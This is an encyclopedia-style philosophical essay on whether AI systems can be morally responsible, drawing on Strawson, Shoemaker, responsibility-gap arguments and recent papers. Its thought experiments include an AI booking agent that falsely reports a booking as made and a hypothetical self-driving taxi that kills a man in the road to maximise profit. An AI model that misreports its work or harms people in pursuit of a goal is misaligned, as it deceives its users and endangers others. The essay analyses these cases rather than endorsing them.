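# Can AI systems take part in blame, praise and repair as moral agents?

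## What blame, praise and repair are, and what taking part requires

A person is morally responsible for an act when others can properly blame or praise her for it. Philosophers have mostly studied this responsibility in adult humans. But AI systems now hold conversations and carry out tasks, people scold and thank them, and the systems produce apologies when something goes wrong. So philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask whether such a system could be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. The answer depends largely on what people are doing when they blame, praise and forgive one another, which is easiest to see in a case involving only people.

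Nadia promises to drive her neighbour Tom to a hospital appointment. She doesn't come, so he misses it, and the next free date is ten weeks away. Tom is angry and tells her so. Nadia explains that she accepted a friend's offer of a day at the coast instead. She admits that she treated his appointment as if it didn't matter, and she apologises, though a full apology has more parts than this. She takes a day's leave to drive him to the new appointment. After a while Tom stops holding it against her.

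Everything Nadia does after Tom's complaint is part of repair, which means putting a wrong right, and forgiveness is one possible response to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Michael McKenna treats such an episode as a conversation. Nadia opens it by staying away, Tom responds to her with anger, and she then accounts for what she did by explaining and apologising. On this model, the conversation fails unless each side understands what the other means.

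Nadia fills only some of the roles in this story, but she could fill them all. She can receive blame and praise. If she had driven Tom through a snowstorm, he would have owed her real thanks. She can give her reasons and make amends, though making amends requires some resources of her own and the ability to act differently next time. If Tom lets her down next month, she can blame him and later forgive him. Blaming has its own conditions. Many philosophers hold that a hypocrite lacks the standing to blame, though others dispute this. If Nadia had never admitted breaking her own promise, Tom could fairly question her right to complain when he broke his.

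### Strawson on resentment

Most of the vocabulary for discussing blame, praise and repair goes back to *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson 1962), a lecture at the British Academy. Strawson wanted to ease the dispute over determinism, the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human choices. To do this, he looked at what people actually feel in their dealings with each other. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the second person in a way you won't resent the first. Your reaction depends on the quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that the act expresses.

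Strawson calls responses of this kind reactive attitudes. Some are personal, such as Tom's resentment or his gratitude. People also feel indignation on behalf of others, and they make the same demand of themselves when they feel guilt or obligation. On his account, someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that their attitude deserved resentment and repudiates that attitude for the future, and someone who forgives accepts the repudiation and gives up the resentment. He thought that the different kinds of reactive attitude go together, and that anyone who had one kind fully developed without a trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint".

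Suppose a lorry hit Nadia's car on the way, or the clinic moved the appointment and nobody told her. Either would be an excuse, which clears her of this one failure but leaves her as responsible a person as before. Tom would drop his resentment because she had shown him no disregard. If Nadia were instead six years old or had advanced dementia, she would have an exemption, because she would not be someone from whom Tom could demand this kind of regard. Strawson divided pleas into these two groups, and Gary Watson later named them.

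People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt. They manage, treat, train or avoid the person. This attitude allows fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. One can fight with such a person but not quarrel with him, and can talk or even negotiate with him but only pretend to reason with him. People can also see ordinary adults this way for a time, out of curiosity or to rest from the strain of involvement, though Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up.

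He argued that people adopt the objective attitude towards someone because that person is in some way incapable of ordinary adult relationships, not because they believe the person's behaviour is determined. If he was right, the fact that a computer program's output follows from its code and input isn't enough to exempt it. The exemption would have to rest on something the program cannot do. Critics reply that determinism might itself reveal an incapacity that all human beings share, in which case the argument from mechanism would apply to people as well as programs.

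### Three senses of responsibility

Strawson draws a single boundary between participants and people who are exempt. Later writers noticed people who fit neither side well. In 1996 Watson distinguished two senses of "responsible". An act is attributable to someone when it shows what she is like or what she stands for. She is accountable for it when others may properly blame her, sanction her or require her to make amends. Accountability exposes a person to harm, so it raises questions of fairness that attributability doesn't. Someone whose wretched upbringing left her with little respect for others may really be cruel, but it may still be unfair to blame or punish her as harshly as anyone else.

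David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added a third sense. A person is answerable for an act when others can properly ask for the reasons that she took to justify it. His examples, as Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, reports them, run as follows:

- **Attributability.** The mother of a serial killer cannot stop caring for him, though she judges him worthless. Her love shows something deep about her, but she has no reasons to offer for it, and asking for them is pointless.
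- **Answerability.** Every year George gives his wife Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, despite her hints. His reasons, if she asks for them, will show what he thinks important. She is disappointed in him and seeks no sanction.
- **Accountability.** Martha finds out that George has been having several affairs. He has broken a demand that defines the marriage, and she swings a golf club at him.

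Smith thinks there is only one kind of responsibility here, answerability, and that Shoemaker has mistaken differences in seriousness for differences in kind. She asks what happens if Martha finally loses her temper over the carnations. Martha's reaction has changed, but George is the same man doing the same thing, so it is hard to see how his responsibility could have changed in kind. Smith suspects that years of shared history do give the killer's mother reasons, but concedes that she sees no way to settle the point by argument.

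Her objection works well against the two stories about George, because he has the same capacities in both. It has less force against the cases in Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, where the capacities differ. Shoemaker builds his theory there on people who seem responsible in some ways and not in others, and he gives each type of responsibility its own required capacities. Talbert (2016) sets out the results in a review of the book, also titled *Responsibility from the Margins*. A psychopath can merit disdain for his cruelty, because it really is his, but he cannot be accountable because he lacks the empathy to take in what his victims demand of him. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be a poor target for criticism of her moral judgment, but someone she has hurt can fittingly demand that she feel what she has done.

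Talbert himself isn't convinced about the psychopath. He suspects that some blaming anger doesn't need a target who can respond, because people feel it toward the dead. Attributionists hold that attributability is enough for holding someone accountable. These disputes are unresolved, but even someone who sides with Smith can ask three separate questions about a doubtful case: whether the conduct shows anything about the one who acted, whether it makes sense to ask for reasons, and whether it makes sense to impose blame or demand amends.

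### Fitting responses and useful ones

Tom's anger may lead Nadia to keep her next promise. Some philosophers have taken such effects to be the whole point of blame. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where a punishment or reward will work as a motive. Strawson replied that the usefulness of blame is "not even the right sort" of basis for blame as people understand it. Schlick's account leaves out that blame is a response to a particular person and what she has already done.

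A response is fitting when its object merits it, whatever good or harm the response does. Fear of something dangerous is fitting even when it makes the danger harder to escape. On one common analysis, resentment is fitting when the person resented showed too little good will. Tom's resentment of Nadia is therefore still fitting if she is beyond improving, even though it achieves nothing. Conversely, a sharp word to a toddler reaching for the stove may work very well, even though resenting the toddler would be absurd. Blaming someone known to be innocent might even deter others, and critics have pressed this case hard against purely forward-looking theories.

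Not everyone puts Strawson on the side of fit. McGeer (2014) reads him as "avowedly consequentialist", meaning that he ultimately justifies these practices by their results. The distinction between fit and results holds on either reading, because a practice as a whole could be justified by its results while the people taking part in it still asked, case by case, what someone deserved.

A harder question is what makes a response such as blame fitting. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, describes two camps. The first holds that the reactive attitudes constitute responsibility, so that to be responsible is, roughly, to be someone whom people hold responsible. The second treats the attitudes as at best a fairly good guide to independent facts, such as those about a person's control and knowledge. The standard worry about the first view is that young children wouldn't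 become responsible if most people began to blame them in earnest. Defenders usually answer that the attitude must also be fitting, so widespread blame alone doesn't make someone responsible. Likewise, surveys in which many people blame a machine show how people respond, but it takes a further argument to show that the machine merits blame.

### Agents and patients

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong because its interests count for their own sake. Ordinary adults are both agents and patients, so the two are easily confused. An infant is a patient but not an agent, since anyone who neglects him wrongs him, but he wrongs nobody when he pulls a lamp off the table. A company seems closer to being an agent but not a patient. People blame an airline for lying to its passengers, demand its reasons and expect it to pay compensation, though philosophers argue over whether a group can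 be an agent in its own right. Hardly anyone thinks that dissolving the airline wrongs the airline itself, as opposed to its staff, customers and shareholders.

An AI system might be a moral agent, a moral patient, both or neither, and evidence about whether it is one isn't automatically evidence about whether it is the other.

Technical usage adds to the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses "agent" for the person or group that acts and "patient" for whoever or whatever the action affects, so a vandalised bus shelter would be a patient. It also distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Computer scientists usually mean that a system can do complex tasks for long periods with no human in the loop, while moral philosophers mean that someone acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own. A system can have a lot of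 the first kind of autonomy and none of the second. Causing a harm is also not enough for moral responsibility, as the examples of the infant and the lamp show.

### The responsibility gap

Both meanings of autonomy are at work in the best-known argument about machines and blame. Andreas Matthias gave it its name in 2004, writing of a growing class of machine actions for which "nobody has enough control" to assume responsibility. Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". Such a weapon, as Oimann and Tollon summarise him, would be competent enough to let its developers and commanders off the hook, and not competent enough to be responsible itself. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

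1. A person is fairly responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. Some machines act in ways that nobody controls or foresees to that degree.
3. So when one of these machines causes harm, it can happen that no person is fairly responsible.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because it lacks the capacities of a moral agent.
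5. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible, however much people want someone to answer for them.

The gap argument is that fault can be missing even when investigators have traced every contribution. This is a stronger claim than saying that fault is spread over many people, which ethicists call the problem of "many hands". The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is an example of many hands. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found a good deal of fault, including software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and careless handling of accident reports, but they could not place the blame on one person.

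Premise 2 is the weak point. A company controls the decision to release its system, even if it may not control what the system does at a given moment. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has defended the principle that someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that she meets the relevant conditions of knowledge. If the company knew, or should have known, that its system sometimes goes wrong in roughly this way, then by this principle it is responsible for the harm. There would then be a real gap only if nobody could have expected the harm even in outline. What people can expect also changes over time. The encyclopedia's entry on computing gives the example of a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than he had expected. At the time one could seriously ask whether he had been negligent,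 but today nobody would accept that excuse.

Oimann and Tollon sort the published replies into three strategies. Some authors argue that a person does meet the ordinary conditions. Others accept that nobody is responsible and say people should treat such harms as accidents. A third group would loosen the conditions. Premise 4 gets less attention in these replies, but it is the premise that concerns the moral agency of AI. If a machine could itself be responsible, there would be someone to blame even where no human was at fault.

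### What a scolding can change

The machines have changed since Matthias wrote. In late 2026, an AI agent is typically a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, such as one to search the web, send an email or run some code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Calling such a system an "agent" does not imply that it is a moral agent.

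Suppose Tom stops relying on neighbours and uses an AI agent to book his hospital transport. A message confirms the booking, but the agent never made it, and he misses the appointment again. He types an angry complaint and receives an apology. When he reproached Nadia, the same person heard him, remembered it and could decide to do better. With a language model, his words might change later behaviour by three routes, and different people control them.

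The quickest route is the text of the current conversation. A model computes each reply from the text in its input, which now includes Tom's complaint, so the complaint can affect every later reply. The agent may well check the next booking twice. The complaint doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. If Tom starts a new conversation, the complaint has no further effect by this route. He has most of the control here because he decides what to type and when to stop. The company that runs the product writes the standing instructions that come before his words and decides what happens when a conversation grows too long to fit in the model's input.

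Stored memory carries some of the text from one conversation into later ones. The product's software saves a note, perhaps that Tom wants proof of every booking, and adds it to the input of his later conversations. The parameters still don't change, and the note normally affects only Tom. The company decides whether the product has a memory and what goes into it. In some designs the model writes the notes under the company's rules. Users can often read the notes, delete them or switch the feature off.

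Only later training changes the model itself. The developer, which may not be the company that runs the product, can use conversations and user ratings to adjust the parameters of a future version. Tom can submit a bad rating or, where the developer allows it, refuse the use of his data, but the developer chooses what to train on and which replies to reward. (Where a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with the skill and hardware can train a copy.) The developer's changes can reach every user of the new version, possibly months after Tom has forgotten the incident, and they may not be the changes he wanted. For example, if the training rewards replies that soothe angry customers, the next version will be better at apologising but no better at booking transport.

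## The view that AI systems are exempt from blame and praise

Tom's AI agent told him his transport was booked when it wasn't. If the transport company's website had shown a false confirmation, a person in the agent's position would have an excuse. Many philosophers think the agent needs no excuse because it is exempt from blame and praise. On this view, Tom shouldn't resent it for the missed appointment, and he shouldn't feel grateful to it when the next booking goes through. He can be annoyed or pleased, as he might be with the weather.

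Some people defend the exemption by arguing that only a conscious being can be responsible. The arguments below are based instead on other things that AI systems lack, and they differ on which of these matters.

### Commitments and probabilities

For Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the missing thing is commitment. His argument concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models:

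1. Only an agent that bears commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its acts as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that responsibility requires.
4. Transformer models have neither the thoughts nor the ability, so they lack this kind of free will.
5. So they are not morally responsible for what they produce.

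The first step separates someone who tells a lie from someone who knocks a person over during an epileptic seizure. The liar's act expresses a commitment, even if a bad one, which she can defend or disown. The second step depends on a distinction between derived and intrinsic intentionality, which are two ways of being about something. A thermometer reading of 22°C has derived intentionality because it is about the room's temperature only when people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. But someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because her thought has intrinsic intentionality, meaning something to her.

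Keshet groups language models with the thermometer. He relies on John Searle's argument that following rules for handling symbols doesn't amount to understanding them, and on Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. If a system learns each word only from its relations to other words, it is hard to see how any of the words could refer to things.

The title of Keshet's paper refers to how a model produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a simple routine then picks one. Suppose that after "Your booking is" the model gives "confirmed" 90% and "pending" 10%. The routine can pick the more likely word every time, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. Raising it from 1 to 2 changes them to 75% and 25%.

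Keshet argues that random draws vary a system's answers without giving it a choice, even though the variation might look like the freedom to have answered otherwise. This is the most secure part of his argument. Tom could send the same request twice and get two different answers, but the draw involves no consideration of whether the booking exists. Tom wouldn't think Nadia any freer if she had tossed a coin to decide whether to drive him. An engineer can also switch the randomness off, and it would be odd if that took away the system's free will.

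But the model computed the 90% from its input before the draw, and the figure would probably have been lower if the input had contained an error message from the website. So someone who thinks that models weigh reasons would say that the weighing happens in that computation. Keshet denies this, even for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several candidate answers. He argues that they select an answer because it is frequent or scores well, without recognising anything as a reason. He adds that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

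### Whether the argument would exempt people too

Like the argument from mechanism that Strawson resisted, Keshet's argument might exempt people as well as programs. A neuroscientist could in principle describe Nadia's decision to go to the coast as signals entering and leaving her brain, with some random noise in between, without mentioning a promise or a choice.

Keshet avoids this result by allowing that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised and that free will, as he understands it, doesn't require a break in the chain of causes. But he describes the operation of language models as "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings", and for all anyone knows, something similar is true of Nadia. If this description doesn't exempt her, it can't exempt the model either. His case for exempting the model then depends on the claim that her states mean something to her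 while the model's states mean nothing to it.

Functionalists would dispute that claim. They hold that a state's causes and effects make it a belief or a desire, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that a system can match human inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. This is a good reply to someone who cares only about behaviour, but functionalists also care about the internal processes that produce it. A functionalist could agree that a huge table of stored answers would have no beliefs and still think that a language model has some. To answer this functionalist, Keshet would have to say which inner organisation people have and models lack.

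Compatibilists think that people can be free even if everything they do has a cause, so long as their acts come from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that models don't meet the condition, because statistical correlations govern what they do. A system governed by correlations may still respond to reasons, though. The correlations describe how the model turns text into more text, while responsiveness to reasons concerns how the output would change if the reasons changed. Tom could partly test this by telling the agent that a missed appointment means a ten-week wait and seeing whether it checks the booking more carefully. If it did, Keshet could still say that the agent doesn't take the checking as its own act, which no such test would settle.

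Keshet's evidence that the states are empty comes largely from training. A model that learns to predict the next word learns which text is likely, whether or not it is true. This fits older models better than recent ones. Keshet notes that many models now also take in images and sound, but replies that text still dominates and that these models often misdescribe what they are given. But if their grounding is limited, then grounding comes in degrees, and he would need to say how much is enough. He also states that sampling plays no part in training, which is wrong for models trained by reinforcement learning. Those models generate their own answers, and developers use a score for each answer (for example, whether a piece of code ran correctly) to adjust the parameters. None of this gives a model commitments, but it makes it harder to argue that nothing in a model could depend on what is true.

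The point about owning one's acts is more convincing. Nadia knew the next morning that her promise still bound her. Tom's agent can write that it will check every booking from now on, but once the conversation ends, nothing holds it to that unless the software has saved a note.

### Standing in the practice

One can also argue for the exemption without making claims about what goes on inside a model. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, which others can challenge her to defend while keeping track of how she does. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation with a language model, only the human does this. People decide whether the output is correct and whether it counts as a reason for anything, and they answer for what they do with it. The model takes on no commitments and has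 nothing to lose when it is wrong. In Fenoglio's view, more capable models wouldn't change this, because greater capability doesn't give a model standing in the practice of making and defending assertions.

Fenoglio considers research on self-monitoring the most direct challenge to his account. In one experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and measured whether the model's reports about its own state changed. They sometimes did, though very unreliably. Fenoglio replies that even an accurate self-report isn't a commitment unless the one making it is open to challenge and sanction, and bears the consequences when others stop taking its word. He accepts that no behaviour could prove that a system meets these conditions, since he never meant the criterion to be behavioural.

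Nadia's neurons raise no difficulty for this account, which requires only that Tom can hold her to her word. But the account makes the exemption depend on how people arrange their practices, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the standing it now lacks. If people can confer standing, the old worry about young children applies again. Something about the candidate must make conferring standing appropriate, so capacities seem to matter after all.

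### Goals and values of its own

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack even the most basic kind of agency, because they pursue objectives that people have fixed for them. They count a bacterium as having this basic agency because it keeps itself alive by constantly adjusting its behaviour, swimming towards nutrients and away from harmful substances.

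This contrast is less sharp than it looks. Tom's agent can try another route when a website rejects its form, and the bacterium didn't choose its goal either. The bacterium does have a stake in the outcome, since it dies if it fails. But having such a stake doesn't make something responsible for what it does. A bear has one too, and as Formosa and colleagues point out, nobody should blame a bear for stealing food from campers.

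Their account of autonomy is more relevant. An autonomous agent sets and ranks its own goals. It chooses from a decent range of worthwhile options, unlike Joseph Raz's man in a pit, who can only decide whether to drink his drop of water now or later. It can also examine and change the values that guide it. They argue that current systems can't examine and change their values, and so resemble people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. But this comparison may not support a full exemption. A terrible upbringing may be a reason to blame someone less harshly, as Watson's work on accountability suggests, but it doesn't usually exempt her altogether. If AI systems are fully exempt, it must be because they can't revise their values, wherever those values came from.

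*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) applies Alfred Mele's view that someone's history can undermine her autonomy, and concludes that a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would still lack autonomy because of how it came to be. This would exempt future systems too, however capable they became. An obvious objection is that children also receive their first values before they can assess them. A defender could reply that developers choose a system's values in much more detail and for their own purposes. Parents do some of this as well, but unlike developers, they can't start again with the same child if they don't like the values that result.

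A condition known as reflexive autonomy avoids the dispute about origins. To meet it, a system must be able to evaluate and revise the code and instructions its makers gave it, and to act on its own reasons. The Phalanx, a naval defence system that can find, track and fire on a target with nobody directing it, is autonomous in the engineer's sense but merely reactive. A soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian has reflexive autonomy but isn't free to use it, so she is excused rather than exempt. A system doesn't have to resemble a human being to meet the condition. States and companies can review and change their own rules, which is one reason some scholars count them as moral agents even though they feel nothing.

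A system seems able to "revise" its values, in the relevant sense, only if its criticism of them can change them. The condition can't require it to edit its own parameters, since nobody rewires her own neurons to become a better person. Editing them wouldn't be enough either. If an engineer let an agent retrain a copy of itself, and it did so only because the task called for it, it would be no closer to having reasons of its own. Tom's agent can write a good criticism of its instructions, and it may refuse to follow one of them, but the standards it applies come from training, and only the developer can make lasting changes to them. Nadia's standards came from other people too, yet what she concludes about them this year may change what she cares about next year. This difference is probably the best ground for exempting the systems of late 2026, but it depends on how companies build and run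 them, so it may not hold for their successors.

Formosa and colleagues also allow that an AI system might one day be a limited moral agent. They illustrate this with toasters, drawing on a scale by the philosopher James Moor. One toaster burns your hand. A better one has a warning light, because its designer thought about burns. An imaginary third toaster turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn you. Even this toaster does too little to count as a moral agent, but a system that reasoned this way across many new and varied situations might count as a limited one. Its makers could perhaps achieve this by combining explicit moral rules with learning from examples. Formosa and colleagues concede that the system's reasoning might be mere pattern matching. If the reasoning were genuine, the system could be a moral agent without being conscious. They think that only conscious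 beings can be moral patients, so people could hold a system without consciousness responsible but could not wrong it.

### The objective attitude

Strawson's categories offer a shorter route to the exemption. One can take the three senses of responsibility in turn and ask whether a current AI system is responsible in any of them:

- **Attributability.** The system cares about nothing, and any values in its output come from the people who designed and deployed it. So its conduct shows nothing about its own character.
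- **Answerability.** The system makes no judgments that it could justify. A streaming service could report that it recommended a film because of what the viewer had watched before, and Daniel Tigard has proposed building systems that respond to such requests. But this gives a cause of the recommendation and doesn't justify it.
- **Accountability.** The system can't weigh Tom's interests, so it can't give them too little weight. It also can't take up his point of view and appreciate what the missed appointment meant to him.

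If all three claims are right, the objective attitude towards the system is the fitting one. Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist. A bystander is furious with the driver and then sees that there isn't one. She may stay angry, because people can't always drop a feeling when they learn that it doesn't fit. But her resentment of the car needs no further explanation, just as a passenger's resentment would need none if turbulence tipped his neighbour's coffee into his lap. Frustration with the car can still be fitting, as it is with a phone that freezes, but wanting to get even with the car isn't.

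This deals with resentment of the car, but a car, unlike turbulence, has a manufacturer. If the company released a car that it should have known was dangerous, the bystander's resentment has a fitting target. Each claim about what the system can't do also needs separate support, because Shoemaker's cases suggest that a being can fail one test and pass another. The claim that it can't weigh interests now looks the least secure. A language model can describe how a missed appointment would harm Tom and change its plan in response. Anyone who denies that this is weighing his interests has to explain what is missing. If they answer that the interests mean nothing to the model, they are relying again on Keshet's premise about intrinsic intentionality.

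### Whether blaming a robot is wrong

Babushkina (2020), in *Robots to Blame?*, argues that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself and fails the rational constraints on blame, as well as those on resentment, forgiveness and punishment. She is concerned with social robots that take over roles only people used to fill, and with how this affects moral practices that people can rationally justify.

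The first claim is easy to support if robots are exempt. Blaming someone for a harm means treating it as a wrong she did. A medical test that gives a false result hasn't made a mistake in the way a careless doctor has, because it wasn't trying to get the answer right. Neither resenting nor forgiving the test would make sense, because it had no ill will.

The second claim needs more support. Blaming an innocent person wrongs that person, but a robot that isn't a moral patient can't be wronged, so the wrong would have to lie somewhere else. It may lie in letting people off. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Wasserziehr warns that the more people humanise AI systems, the easier it becomes for the systems' creators to dodge responsibility. For example, a hospital that misses a tumour might tell the patient that the AI got it wrong. That explanation leaves out the doctor who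 relied on the software without learning its limits and the manager who bought it, and the patient is left angry with something that, on this view, can't answer her.

The hospital wrongs this patient through the effects of its blame, but Babushkina claims that blaming a robot is wrong in itself. One could argue for her claim by saying that we owe it to victims to blame the right party, so blaming a machine fails them whatever the consequences. But sometimes the victim does the blaming. If Tom swears at his agent in an empty kitchen and then rings the company to complain, he may be briefly irrational, but it is hard to see whom he has wronged.

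## The view that an AI system's conduct can show good or ill will

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some AI systems that exist now, or probably will soon, can literally show ill will or a lack of good will in what they do. They reject one argument for exempting AI systems, which is that the systems' conduct shows nothing about their own character because any values in it belong to the people who designed and deployed them. If Altehenger, Menges and Schulte are right, such systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense.

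They use "blame" in a fairly mild sense. Someone who blames a system in this sense judges it to be, say, ruthless, and disapproves of what it did. She needn't feel resentment or indignation, or think that the system deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that Tom's resentment of his booking agent is fitting.

### Two taxi drivers

Travis drives an SUV taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that he earns most by driving fast, and that keeping to the traffic rules usually helps, except when nobody is watching. One night he is driving down a long, narrow lane when he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is around, so he drives over the man.

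Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit, and it has learned the same things about traffic rules. It monitors its passengers and surroundings, so it registers that it is dark, the passengers are distracted and a man is lying in the lane. It infers that driving over him is the most efficient way to reach its goal, and it does so.

Travis doesn't hate the man, but the man's life counts for nothing with him, and that is enough to make him blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues ask why the same shouldn't go for Tesber. The obvious answer is that Travis really doesn't care about the man, whereas a car can be "indifferent" only in the way that the weather can. To rebut this, they need an account of caring that fits people and doesn't assume from the start that only people can care. (Someone who agrees with Keshet will object even earlier, when the story describes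 Tesber as learning and inferring.)

### What it takes to care

They find their account in *In Praise of Desire*, a 2014 book by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. To care about something, on this account, is to desire it intrinsically, that is, for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A person is blameworthy for what she does if either of these facts explains it:

- she has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad;
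- she lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good.

The explanation has to make sense of the act as something the agent did for reasons. A landslide also lacks any desire to spare people, but it isn't blameworthy because it doesn't act for reasons. The desire can be for the whole of what is right or for part of it. If utilitarianism were the correct moral theory, a desire to maximise happiness would be a desire for the whole. Desires to relieve suffering, to tell the truth or to avoid killing people are probably desires for part of it, whichever theory is correct. Travis is blameworthy because he has no desire to avoid killing people. The car Tesber, as described, has no such desire either, since profit is all it wants on the road. This assumes that a car can want things, which still has to be shown.

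Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so Altehenger and colleagues apply four theories to Tesber. On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit, and this tendency doesn't depend on a more basic one, so it has an intrinsic desire for profit. A critic might deny that Tesber's representations are beliefs, perhaps because they play no part in producing speech, but that would also mean denying beliefs and desires to infants, most animals and people who have lost their language through brain damage.

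Teleofunctionalists hold that a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour, much as the function of a heart is to pump blood. In animals, evolution or learning gives a state its function. Tesber has no evolutionary history, but most teleofunctionalists would accept that a designer's intentions can also give a state its function.

Arpaly and Schroeder favour the reward theory. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile makes a learning signal more likely, and the signal strengthens the link between seeing her step and moving his foot back, so he will probably make the same move next time. According to the reward theory, for Louis to want people to smile at him is just for his learning system to respond to smiles in this way. Reinforcement learning gives some AI systems a similar mechanism.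 If Tesber has one that responds to higher profits, it wants profit in the same sense.

On the phenomenological theory, a desire is a disposition to have feelings, such as pleasure on learning that one has got what one wanted, so Tesber seems to have no desires. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so nobody can be sure that a machine lacks feelings. The functionalist theories give a positive reason to think that Tesber has desires, but this reply shows only that it might. Someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling can therefore accept the reply and still decline to blame the car.

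### How a missing desire explains an act

Tesber wouldn't have driven over the man if it had wanted to avoid killing people, but this doesn't show that the missing desire explains what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the point with failed crops. The crops would have survived if the rains had come or if aliens had given eternal life to every creature on Earth, but only the missing rain explains why they failed.

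The difference is that the rains could easily have come. Philosophers often express this in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone. A world is nearer the less it differs from the actual one. An absence explains something only if the missing thing is present and makes a difference in some nearby worlds. Altehenger and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition and leave the full theory to others.

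They think that the taxi Tesber meets the condition. Its programmers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have acquired one by learning in a different environment, and then it would have stopped. But biology prevents a dog or a toddler from having such a sophisticated desire. There is no nearby world in which the dog has it, so the lack of it doesn't explain why the dog bit someone. They use this difference to try to justify blaming the taxi but not the dog or the toddler.

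The test makes blameworthiness depend on what somebody else could have done. Suppose a vet invents a cheap injection that gives dogs a lasting concern for human life. If an untreated dog then mauled a child, there would be nearby worlds in which it had received the injection and held back. But the dog would be exactly the same as it would have been without the invention, and it is hard to believe that the injection's existence could make it blameworthy.

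The test may also exclude people whom the account ought to include. Suppose a man was born indifferent to others and no treatment could change him. He doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he will if it suits him. There may be no nearby world in which he cares about not killing people, in which case his lack of that concern wouldn't explain what he does. Yet he resembles Shoemaker's psychopath, whose cruelty merits disdain.

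A more natural reason to exempt the dog and the toddler is that they don't understand what it is to kill someone. But then Tesber would have to pass this harder test too. Detecting a man in the road and calculating the delay he would cause doesn't require any grasp of what his death would mean.

### Whether the account blames too much

Critics may object that the account makes too many creatures blameworthy, because rattlesnakes, pigs and small children also have intrinsic desires and lack moral ones. Altehenger and colleagues reply first with the nearby-worlds test. They add that even if the test failed and a dog turned out to be blameworthy, this would mean only that people could fittingly judge the dog badly and disapprove of what it did, not that anyone had to punish it.

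This fallback is safer than the test, but it makes the conclusion less interesting. If a rattlesnake can be blameworthy in this sense, then showing that Tesber is blameworthy doesn't show that it belongs with responsible adults.

Many people will find it absurd to blame a taxi, and may conclude that something must be wrong with the account of blameworthiness or with the theories of desire. Altehenger and colleagues say that such a flaw would also be worth knowing about, because several of these theories are influential. They also think that blaming a taxi seems less absurd once one remembers how little they are claiming. They would also say that a healthcare robot that acted from an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will, and that a combat drone that wanted only to kill people, whoever they were, would show ill will.

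The claim is so modest that it may do little to close responsibility gaps. The dead man's family could fittingly condemn Tesber as ruthless, but Tesber's blameworthiness wouldn't give them anyone to punish or anyone who owes them an explanation. Altehenger and colleagues accept this and don't suggest that blaming machines could replace safety incentives or compensation schemes.

### Companies as a precedent

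List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues for a more demanding kind of responsibility. He starts from companies and states, which people already hold responsible even though they aren't human beings. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed that gap.

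This needn't clear the staff of blame. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* (2023) explains that when philosophers blame BP for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, that leaves open whether any particular employee is also to blame.

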